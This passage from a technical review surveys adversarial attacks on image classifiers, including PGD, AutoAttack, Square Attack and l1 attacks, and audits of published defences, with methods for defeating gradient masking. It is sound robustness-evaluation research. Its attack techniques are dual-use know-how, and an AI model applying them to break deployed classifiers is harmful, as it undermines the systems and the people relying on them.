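Attacks stronger than PGD can also miss the smallest adversarial perturbation. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) used AutoAttack to look for the smallest adversarial ℓ∞ perturbation of 40 images on each of three MNIST networks, 120 cases in total. A verifier then found smaller perturbations in 53.3% of the cases, and these were 26.3% smaller on average.

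None of this refutes the conjecture as Mądry and colleagues stated it. They allowed that higher maxima of the loss might exist and claimed only that gradient methods would not find them. Trying other gradient methods on the same networks would test that claim.

### Later attacks on the two networks

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released their networks and invited others to attack them. Their *MNIST Challenge* published a leaderboard for attackers with full knowledge of the network. Their own first entries used 100-step PGD, which left 92.52% robust accuracy with one run and 89.62% with 50 restarts. The best entry, Siyuan Yi's Guided Local Attack of August 2021, left 88.00%, and the challenge stopped accepting submissions in May 2022. Nearly four years of work had lowered robust accuracy by 1.62 percentage points from the 50-restart result, less than the 2.90 points by which restarts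 had lowered it.

PGD itself could achieve much of that improvement. Gowal and colleagues reached 89.03% with the same 100 steps and 50 restarts by tuning the attack. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, they reached 88.21%, 21 images in 10,000 short of the best entry. They report that the usual settings (signed steps of a fixed size on the standard training loss) were suboptimal for every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year.

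On the CIFAR-10 network, extra restarts lowered accuracy much less. The original PGD entry, with 20 steps and 10 restarts, left accuracy at 45.21%, and tuned PGD, with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts, left it at 44.51%. MultiTargeted lowered it to 44.05% with the same number of gradient steps. Even with a single restart per incorrect class, MultiTargeted did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. This suggests that for some images, almost every random start leads PGD towards a class for which the attack fails, when targeting a different class would succeed.

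Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the conjecture more directly by comparing losses. Their Auto-PGD begins with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. On 1,000 test images for each of the two networks, they compared it with fixed-step PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, using seven step sizes. At every step size, the fixed-step runs levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD, so a first-order attack could reach a higher loss than fixed-step PGD.

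The effect on accuracy was usually small. Across 43 models, robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under Auto-PGD on the standard training loss and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best.

Two attacks that use no gradients also did surprisingly well. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is a random search that proposes changes and keeps those that help. SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), uses only the network's responses to the inputs it submits. Each was limited to 5,000 queries per image. The table compares them with the gradient attacks on the released networks, whose accuracy on unaltered images differs slightly from the accuracy reported in the 2017 paper.

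| Attack | Uses gradients | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| SignHunter | no | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| Square Attack | no | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| PGD, original entry with restarts | yes | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| PGD, tuned, with many more steps and restarts | yes | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | yes | 88.43% | 44.05% |
| AutoAttack | partly | 88.50% | 44.04% |

On MNIST, Square Attack alone beat the best gradient attack in AutoAttack, which left the network with 90.57% accuracy. Tuned PGD did slightly better than Square Attack, but it was allowed up to 1.8 million gradient steps per image. Gowal and colleagues explain that this network's loss is far from smooth or linear near the test images, so PGD needs many restarts to escape low local maxima. On CIFAR-10, gradients were a much better guide, and Square Attack was much weaker than the gradient attacks.

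The conjecture therefore held up fairly well on these two networks, provided that PGD had enough restarts. On CIFAR-10, the original PGD entry found about 97% of the failures found by the strongest attack in the table. On MNIST, it found about 85% of the failures found by the best leaderboard entry, but a single 100-step run found only 57%. How well the conjecture held up also depends on what counts as PGD. MultiTargeted and Auto-PGD are variants of it, so their success is evidence against the usual settings more than against the general method.

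### Three readings of "PGD is strong"

People who call PGD strong may mean that it beats earlier attacks, that it comes close to the best any gradient method can do, or that a model that survives it is secure. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

PGD clearly beats the one-step attack on both of the 2017 networks. This is the only conclusion from those results that doesn't depend on how close PGD gets to the maximum loss.

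There is good evidence that well-tuned PGD comes close to the best gradient attack on the two released networks, but these networks are favorable cases for PGD. Both owe their robustness to training on PGD examples, whereas PGD can fail almost completely on a model with gradient masking. PGD's strength also depends on the perturbation limit. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tested several MNIST networks under an ℓ2 limit, on the first 500 test images. The stronger of its two PGD versions gave robust accuracies that were on average 10.11% above the lowest that any of the attacks achieved, and 50.4% above in the worst case. I would not assume, without checking, that PGD comes as close to the best attack on a new model as it does on the released networks.

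The data do not show that withstanding PGD guarantees security. Mądry and colleagues wrote of "guaranteed robustness" for networks trained against PGD, but accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and exact solvers found adversarial perturbations that PGD missed.

Even a real guarantee would apply only to the chosen set of allowed changes. *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018) lowered the accuracy of the MNIST challenge network to 9.79%, about the level of random guessing among ten digits, with an attack that did not have to keep changes small. Comparing this result with the leaderboard is somewhat unfair by the paper's own account, but it shows that robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 does not make a network secure in general.

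### Loss curves as a measure of robustness

Mądry and colleagues used the loss to judge the attack. Durgule asked whether how the loss changes during an attack also indicates how robust the model is. The study compared three Fashion-MNIST classifiers, one with standard training and two trained against PGD with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each, Durgule recorded a single 20-step PGD run on 3,000 images that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack.

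The loss rose sharply on the classifier with standard training and slowly on the other two, which had similar curves and average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. That similarity is unsurprising because the attacks had a budget of 0.1, where the two classifiers' robust accuracies were also close, at 73.0% and 75.3%. Durgule contrasts the similar losses with robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2, which was 8.35% for one classifier and 68.24% for the other. This comparison shows that a loss curve at one budget can't predict robustness at a larger one, but not that loss curves fail to track robustness at the budget where they were recorded.

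Durgule also measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if it turns by a right angle. The paper's abstract describes the two adversarially trained classifiers as having similar alignment patterns, but the detailed results contradict this. At the first step, the average alignment was 0.758 for the classifier trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The classifier that withstood the larger budget had the less stable gradients, so stable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness.

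Durgule found that the step at which the label first changed separated the classifiers best. The classifier with standard training usually failed after the first step. The one trained at 0.1 failed at various steps throughout the run, and the one trained at 0.2 kept its label for many images through all 20 steps. This measure has an advantage over the loss because it directly records whether and when the attack succeeds.

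Even so, it can't show much difference between the two adversarially trained classifiers at a budget of 0.1. In the full test with three restarts, about 85% and 89% of the images they had originally classified correctly survived, so only the remaining 11% to 15% could show a difference in timing. The evidence is also narrow, because a single author tested one small network design, with two convolutional layers, on one dataset.

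## Re-tests of published defences and how PGD's strength is checked

PGD did well against the two networks from 2017, but it has failed almost completely against other models that different attacks easily fooled. Croce and Hein re-tested one CIFAR-10 classifier whose robust accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with the usual training loss. It fell to 0.49% when they switched to another loss and added restarts. A PGD result is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked how the attack was run.

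### What makes a PGD run weak

A PGD run with too few steps stops while the loss is still rising. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) points to two defences whose original tests used only 7 and 10 steps. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that 17 encoders (networks that turn an input into a list of features) lost at least 20 percentage points when the attack went from 10 steps to 200, with five restarts in both cases.

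The step size matters too. Ten steps of ε/20 move a coordinate by at most half the budget, and steps that are too large jump back and forth over a peak in the loss. Running PGD from a single start is also risky, as the earlier MNIST results showed.

A less obvious problem is a saturated loss. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p_y that the model gives the correct class. Its gradient is

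$$\nabla L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla f_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla f_i,$$

where f_i is the score of class i. Suppose three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the gradient is usable. Now multiply every score by 100. The classifier still gives the same answer to every input, but the second class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Every term in the gradient is then zero, and PGD stays where it started.

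On one CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, so PGD barely worked. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, was enough to make the measured robust accuracy much lower.

Saturation is one form of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause masking, and a remedy for each.

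- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, yet moving a pixel from 0.24 to 0.27 changes its rounded value from 0.2 to 0.3. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had left its input unchanged.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomize the input or the network. One gradient may reflect mostly the random draw, so the attacker averages over many draws.
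- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** often come from defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output. The attacker describes the input through another variable, chosen so that the repeated computation leaves the input unchanged and the gradient can bypass it.

The software can also be at fault. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular attack libraries returned the last point of a run, even when an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one did not.

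### Checks that expose a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues include similar tests in a longer checklist. Most of these tests compare PGD with something that should do worse.

| Check | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Success rate stays the same | The attack had not converged |
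| Run a one-step attack | It breaks fewer images than PGD | PGD gets stuck at a local peak |
| Raise the budget | Success rate climbs, eventually to 100% | The attack is failing |
| Try 10,000 or more random changes per image | They break fewer images than PGD | The gradient is misleading |
| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It breaks very few images that PGD misses | Gradient masking |
| Reuse adversarial examples made for a similar model | They break fewer images than PGD | Gradient masking |

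The budget check works because the limit on robust accuracy is known in advance. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give all of them the same label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. If a model's accuracy under PGD is 40% at this budget, the attack has failed, regardless of which model is being tested.

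Carlini and colleagues recommend making these comparisons image by image. Two attacks can have the same average success rate while one breaks many images that the other misses.

Passing the checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five warning signs of masking don't cover every case, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test. The paper focuses on defences that inject random noise into the network.

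A more direct check is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) does this by building a new two-class classifier from the defended model's features so that every test image has an adversarial example within the allowed set. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the new classifier. Because an adversarial example always exists, any failure to find one shows that the attack is too weak. An attack that passes this test could still miss harder examples in the original model.

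Pintor and colleagues automated several checks. One flags an attack run as unfinished if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of its total progress on the loss. Another samples 100 points very close to the input and flags the model if the loss varies by 10% or more on average, a sign of noisy gradients. They compare the method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

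### Three audits of published defences

Much of this advice came from re-testing defences that had looked strong in their own papers. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to withstand attackers with full knowledge but had no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially while staying within the limits set in each defence's paper. Four of the seven had 0% accuracy left.

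The other two defences used adversarial training and did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack, and its claims held up in the audit. The other defence kept 15% at half the perturbation budget.

Croce and Hein's 2020 audit was broader but less tailored, running the same four attacks with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without random components, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, their result was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts, a test that requires far more computation. All nine results for randomized defences were also lower than reported, seven by more than 10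 points.

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they examined, using only existing techniques. Their attacks were simpler than those in the defence papers, usually plain gradient descent on a better-chosen loss.

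Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that each illustrated a different idea, so their 13 out of 13 isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. They did choose the defences before they knew the results, and they reported every case. The ICLR audit covered everything that met its criteria, so its count is more representative, but only of one conference in 2018. We can't infer much from either count about models published since.

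Researchers then adopted a fixed set of attacks as a minimum test, but they still expect the designer of an unusual defence to test it with an adaptive attack, one made for that defence. Neither test can replace the other. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences and that adaptive attacks can't be automated, while Croce and Hein wanted a test that didn't depend on the tester's skill.

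AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks, became the usual choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack for its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image counts as robust if it survives all four. The first two attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD) and use 100 steps per run.

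APGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed set. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a 100-step run, it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size in either of two cases:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or
- the last review left the step size alone and the best loss hasn't improved since.

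After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. With a budget of 8/255, the first step is 16/255. If at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size stays the same; otherwise it halves to 8/255. Halving fixes the earlier example, in which steps of 0.02 jumped back and forth over a peak at 0.03. Ignoring momentum, a step of 0.01 from the point 0.02 lands on the peak.

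The first APGD attack uses cross-entropy. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that doesn't saturate. "Logits" is another word for the class scores. The basic version is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{f_y - \max_{i\neq y} f_i}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}},$$

where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The top of the fraction is the margin, so the loss becomes positive when the attack succeeds. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100, it is −200/400, which is also −0.5. Multiplying the scores by a constant no longer hides the gradient.

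AutoAttack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, using a targeted version of the DLR loss. This helps for the same reason that MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD. On one CIFAR-10 defence, switching from untargeted to targeted DLR lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

Changing the loss mattered more than changing the step rule. Across 43 models, APGD's step rule lowered average robust accuracy by less than a point with the cross-entropy loss, while switching to DLR lowered it by 4.4 points with fixed steps and 5.5 points with APGD. Maximizing the negative of the margin directly worked about as well as DLR on average, but did up to 21 points worse on some models.

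The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than maximising the loss within a given budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and calculates the nearest point on it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the distance to a flat boundary is the margin divided by the sum of its absolute derivatives. If the margin is 2 and the derivatives sum to 80, the boundary is 0.025 away, inside a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. FAB moves towards that point while staying close to the original image, then recalculates because the real boundary is curved. Once it finds a misclassified point, it moves part of the way back towards the original image to look for a smaller change.

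Rescaling the scores multiplies the margin and the derivatives by the same factor, so it doesn't affect FAB's estimate of the distance. FAB still needs informative gradients, and on some defences it finds almost no adversarial examples.

Square Attack, the last of the four, uses only the model's scores. It picks a random square patch of the image, shifts each colour channel inside the patch up or down to the edge of the budget, and keeps the result if it improves the attack's objective. The squares shrink during the run, so the attack starts with large changes and moves on to small corrections.

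The four attacks have different weaknesses. On the model where targeted APGD did worst relative to the others, it left robust accuracy less than 12 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest gaps for the other attacks were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy.

### How an attack without gradients can beat PGD

PGD can lose to Square Attack even though both search the same ℓ∞ set and PGD has more information. This is because a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change to the input, and the attack can make changes of up to ε.

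Suppose the margin depends on one coordinate's change δ as

$$m(\delta) = 0.2 - 10\,\delta + 0.02\,\sin(2000\,\delta),$$

and δ can range from −0.03 to 0.03. The overall trend is downwards as δ increases, with a small ripple on top. The ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.02, but it is so steep that it controls the gradient. At δ = 0 the derivative is −10 + 40 = 30, which sends PGD in the wrong direction. The same is true at about 42% of all points. An attack that simply tries δ = 0.03 gets a margin of about −0.11 and succeeds at once. Random search can ignore the ripple because it compares the results of large moves.

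One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke has a similar effect by design. Called k-Winners-Take-All, it keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which outputs survive, so the scores jump about and the gradient says little about larger changes. Croce and Hein got these results for it on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
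|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Original paper's evaluation | 52.4% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

FAB found nothing at all, and Square Attack did better than either version of APGD.

Square Attack can also be the strongest attack on models whose designers didn't intend to hide gradients. On all nine MNIST models in the audit, with a budget of 0.3, it lowered robust accuracy at least as much as any of the other three attacks. By the usual check, this is a sign of gradient masking, but it doesn't mean these defences are worthless, since Mądry and colleagues' network still kept more than 88% robust accuracy. When a gradient-free attack does better than PGD, the PGD figure is too high, but the tester still has to measure by how much.

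### The gap on recent robust models

On current adversarially trained models, most of AutoAttack's advantage comes from its second attack. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (*Less Is More?*, 2025) added AutoAttack's four attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using three adversarially trained models from RobustBench and a fourth whose defence relies on obfuscated gradients. The table gives the percentage of images on which each combination succeeded, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and no random starts. The last column gives the average number of forward and backward passes per image on the first model.

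| Attacks | WideResNet | ResNet-18 | XCiT transformer | Obfuscated gradients | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 64.3 | 196 |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 75.6 | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 6,683 |

APGD on cross-entropy alone therefore overstated robust accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points on the three ordinary models and by 22.2 points on the fourth. Plain PGD would probably overstate it slightly more, since its fixed step size made it 0.84 points weaker on average in the 2020 comparison.

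Melis and colleagues conclude that FAB and Square Attack aren't worth the computation on standard robust models. That holds for these three models, where the two attacks took more than three quarters of the computation and added at most 0.1 points. But a tester often doesn't know beforehand whether a new model masks its gradients, and on the one model that did, Square Attack found adversarial examples for another 10.9% of the images. Dropping FAB therefore looks like a safer way to reduce the computation than dropping Square Attack.

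Models have become considerably more robust by this measure. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the 2017 network kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best model in the 2020 audit kept 59.53%. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 CIFAR-10 models, mostly from RobustBench, and the two best kept 67.8% on a sample of 1,000 images. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the best of ten models kept 53.9% with a budget of 4/255.

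These tests take a long time, partly because AutoAttack runs every attack on the images that survive. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), Pan, Wu and colleagues estimated that testing the two models then at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard would take about 115 and 177 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Criticism of AutoAttack as the standard

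AutoAttack gives one upper bound on robust accuracy but does not show how far below it the true figure lies. Researchers have tried to estimate that distance by comparing many attacks.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench* (2025), gave 102 implementations of 20 attacks the same allowance of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They then recorded the smallest successful change that each one found. Taking the smallest change found by any attack for each image gives an empirical best attack. To score the others, they plot robust accuracy against the budget and compare the areas under the curves:

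$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}.$$

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack has broken every image, and each A is the area under an attack's curve up to ε₀. Suppose ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 0.1, and the areas are 0.045 for the attack and 0.040 for the best one. Subtracting each area from ρε₀, which is 0.09, gives 0.045 and 0.050, so the attack's optimality is 0.045/0.050, or 90%.

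Under ℓ∞ limits on CIFAR-10, the best implementation of plain PGD averaged 93.2% over five models, while APGD averaged 97.5% and its targeted version 97.6%. The comparison is slightly unfair to PGD because it is based on the smallest successful change, and PGD looks for any successful change within a fixed budget. Cinà and colleagues had to combine PGD with a search over budgets to find the smallest one.

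Differences between implementations were sometimes much larger than differences between algorithms. On ImageNet, APGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code, which used a different loss by default. Under an ℓ1 limit on CIFAR-10, APGD fell from 90.9% to 26% in another library, whose default of five random starts used up the allowance too early. A paper that names only "APGD" or "PGD" therefore leaves out details that may decide the result.

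Pan and colleagues showed that a single attack can do better than AutoAttack with a fraction of the computation. Their constraint-relaxation attack targets one wrong class at a time and temporarily lets the search leave the allowed set. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the first ten steps may go as far as 12/255. The limit then returns to 8/255, drops to 4/255 for a single step, and returns to 8/255 again. Later cycles repeat this pattern with smaller changes to the limit. Leaving the set can take the search around a region of low loss that would otherwise have trapped it. Only perturbations within the original budget count as successes.

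The attack found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, with about 1/38 as many forward passes and 1/16 as many backward passes. This is strong evidence that AutoAttack is inefficient, but a count of wins doesn't show how much AutoAttack overstates robust accuracy. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) suggests that the overstatement is small for leading models. A combination of 17 attacks brought the robust accuracy of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences at most 0.99 percentage points below AutoAttack's estimate.

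Scionis and colleagues also object to ranking models at a single budget. When they ranked models at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2 limits, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Some movement is inevitable, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images. It is more serious when two models change places above the standard budget, because the leaderboard then favours the one that fails sooner as the budget grows. Scionis and colleagues found only one such pair under ℓ∞ limits.

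As an alternative, they built sets of attacks that look for the smallest successful change, chosen to match the best results of a larger pool as closely as possible. On 13 models not used to choose them, these sets used 12,000 passes per image and lowered robust accuracy at the standard ℓ2 budget by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack lowered it by an average of 0.2 points more than the sets.

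These comparisons can show that AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples, but they can't show how many were missed by every attack in the pool. The pool that Scionis and colleagues used also contains only gradient-based attacks, so they acknowledge that it doesn't give faithful results for models with masked gradients. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

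## Contests under a limit on total change: one coordinate per step or many

Under an ℓ1 limit, PGD that moves one coordinate per step is a weak attack, and the attacks that replaced it move dozens or even hundreds at a time. This is surprising because an ℓ1 limit should suit sparse attacks: when the margin is linear, the best change is to a single coordinate.

### Moving the top one per cent

Tramèr and Boneh put the weakness down to slow progress. On a CIFAR-10 image, 100 one-coordinate steps can reach at most 100 of the 3,072 coordinates. Once the budget is spent, the projection also has to shrink the earlier changes to make room for each new one. Their alternative, sparse ℓ1 descent (SLIDE), moves a fixed share of the coordinates in every step:

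$$e_i = \begin{cases}\mathrm{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| \ge P_q(|g|)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta + \gamma\,\frac{e}{\|e\|_1}\Big)$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss, P_q(|g|) is the q-th percentile of the derivatives' absolute values, γ is the step size and Π is the projection onto the ℓ1 limit. Dividing e by its ℓ1 norm splits the step equally among the chosen coordinates. With q at 99% and γ = 2, SLIDE moves the 31 coordinates with the largest absolute derivatives by about 0.065 each. It skips any coordinate already at 0 or 1 that the gradient would push out of range.

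Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with one-coordinate PGD and with a Frank-Wolfe attack from *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). At each step, a Frank-Wolfe method finds the allowed point that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. If the allowed set is convex, the search stays inside it without projection. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) had already described such an attack for ℓ∞ limits. The ℓ1 version sorts the coordinates by the size of their derivatives, then moves towards the point where as many of the top ones as the budget allows are at the edge of their range.

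On undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, SLIDE with a well-chosen q reached a much higher loss than either rival in runs of up to 1,000 steps. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the Frank-Wolfe attack does worse because its steps shrink. Its k-th step is of order 1/k in size, so the first few steps largely determine where it ends up, which is fine for a convex problem but risky when the loss has many local peaks. They published this comparison only as loss curves, and a higher loss matters little on models that are so easy to fool, since SLIDE left the undefended CIFAR-10 model with 0.2% accuracy at a budget of about 7.8.

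In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) report accuracy figures for more robust models. They ran SLIDE for 100 steps on 12 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ1 budget of 12, varying how many coordinates moved in each step. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images for four of the models and the average for all 12. The last column gives results for their own attack, ℓ1-APGD, run for the same number of steps.

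| Model | 3 coordinates | 9 | 31 | 92 | 307 | ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ1 attacks | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 47.0% | 37.6% | 32.3% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 27.1% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 34.0% | 23.6% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 59.4% | 8.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 28.2% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 45.4% | 41.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 50.5% | 43.4% | 38.0% | 42.5% | 62.6% | 33.6% |

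Steps that change 3 coordinates are much weaker than steps that change 31, and steps that change 307 are weaker still on average. Of the five settings, 31 coordinates worked best on eight models, 92 on three, and 3 on one.

That one exception is k-Winners-Take-All, whose scores change abruptly when the input changes slightly. SLIDE's total step was about 3, so when it changed three coordinates per step, each could cross its whole range at once, but when it changed 31, each moved by only about 0.1. Large moves probably helped for the same reason that Square Attack did well on this defence. An ℓ1 version of Square Attack beat every setting of SLIDE, leaving 20.2% accuracy.

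### Projecting onto the right set

SLIDE also leaves part of its budget unused, because it projects onto the ℓ1 limit before clipping to the valid range. Suppose the input is (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.5, and a step proposes raising both coordinates by 0.6. Projection onto the ℓ1 limit subtracts the same amount from both changes until they add up to 0.5, which gives (0.25, 0.25). But the first coordinate can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping reduces the changes to (0.10, 0.25). These add up to 0.35, and because clipping comes last, the step can't add the remaining 0.15 to the second coordinate.

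Croce and Hein project onto the intersection of the two constraints instead. If v is the proposed change and r_i is the room coordinate i has in that direction, the exact projection is

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(v_i)\,\max\big\{0,\ \min(|v_i| - \lambda,\ r_i)\big\}.$$

If the clipped changes already fit the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise, it is the value that makes them add up to exactly the budget. In the example, λ is 0.2 and the result is (0.10, 0.40). Finding λ requires sorting the coordinates' breakpoints once, so the exact projection takes about as much computation as the ordinary ℓ1 projection. The Frank-Wolfe attack's designers avoided PGD because they considered this projection too complicated.

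Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never ends further from the original image in ℓ1 distance than the exact method, and that it ends strictly closer under mild conditions. In their simulations, this shortfall in distance was largest for steps that changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, and SLIDE usually changes 31. With such steps, parts of the allowed set are very hard for the attack to reach.

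The valid range also changes which step is best. On a linear loss, the attacker should move the most sensitive coordinate as far as it can go, then the next, until the budget runs out. For a budget of 12 and pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this takes 24.7 coordinates on average, so the one-coordinate rule is wrong at this budget even for a linear model.

Even 25 coordinates per step would be slow in a run of 100 steps, so ℓ1-APGD starts with many and then reduces the number. Its first steps move a fifth of all coordinates, or 614 on CIFAR-10. Every four steps of a 100-step run, it counts how many coordinates of the best point so far differ from the original, and it moves two thirds of that number in each of the next steps. Towards the end, the number of coordinates changed per step is usually about twice the budget, close to the theoretical figure.

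The step size starts at the full budget. If the number of coordinates has fallen by 5% or less since the last review, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. If the number has fallen by more than 5%, the attack returns to the full step size and restarts from the best point. The version in the table also spends the first 30% of its steps within three times the budget and the next 30% within twice the budget, then projects back to the actual budget for the rest.

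With 100 steps each, ℓ1-APGD left a lower robust accuracy than default SLIDE on 11 of the 12 models, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. It also beat the best of SLIDE's five settings on those 11, so tuning the number of coordinates was not enough for SLIDE to match it. On an ImageNet model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of 60, robust accuracy was 6.3% under ℓ1-APGD and 11.5% under SLIDE. These comparisons test the projection, the adaptive steps and the enlarged budget together, but Croce and Hein's loss curves show that the exact projection alone improved almost every attack they tried it in.

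Better attacks also showed that earlier estimates of ℓ1 robustness were too high. Croce and Hein combined ℓ1-APGD with ℓ1 versions of FAB and Square Attack to make an ℓ1 AutoAttack. It reduced one model's robust accuracy to 7.6%, compared with the 59.6% its designers had reported. For two models trained against several norms at once, robust accuracy was 46.8% and 46.5%, down from the reported 54.0% and 53.0%.

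Changing a fixed number of coordinates per step can also cause problems in adversarial training. Croce and Hein trained a model on 10-step SLIDE with 31 coordinates per step. It stayed robust to that attack, but its accuracy under 100-step ℓ1-APGD fell close to 0%. They hypothesize that the model had seen changes of only one level of sparsity. Tramèr and Boneh had encountered a similar problem and drew q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each training attack. Training on 10-step ℓ1-APGD avoided the failure and produced a model with 60.3% accuracy under the ℓ1 AutoAttack.

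### Capping the change to each coordinate

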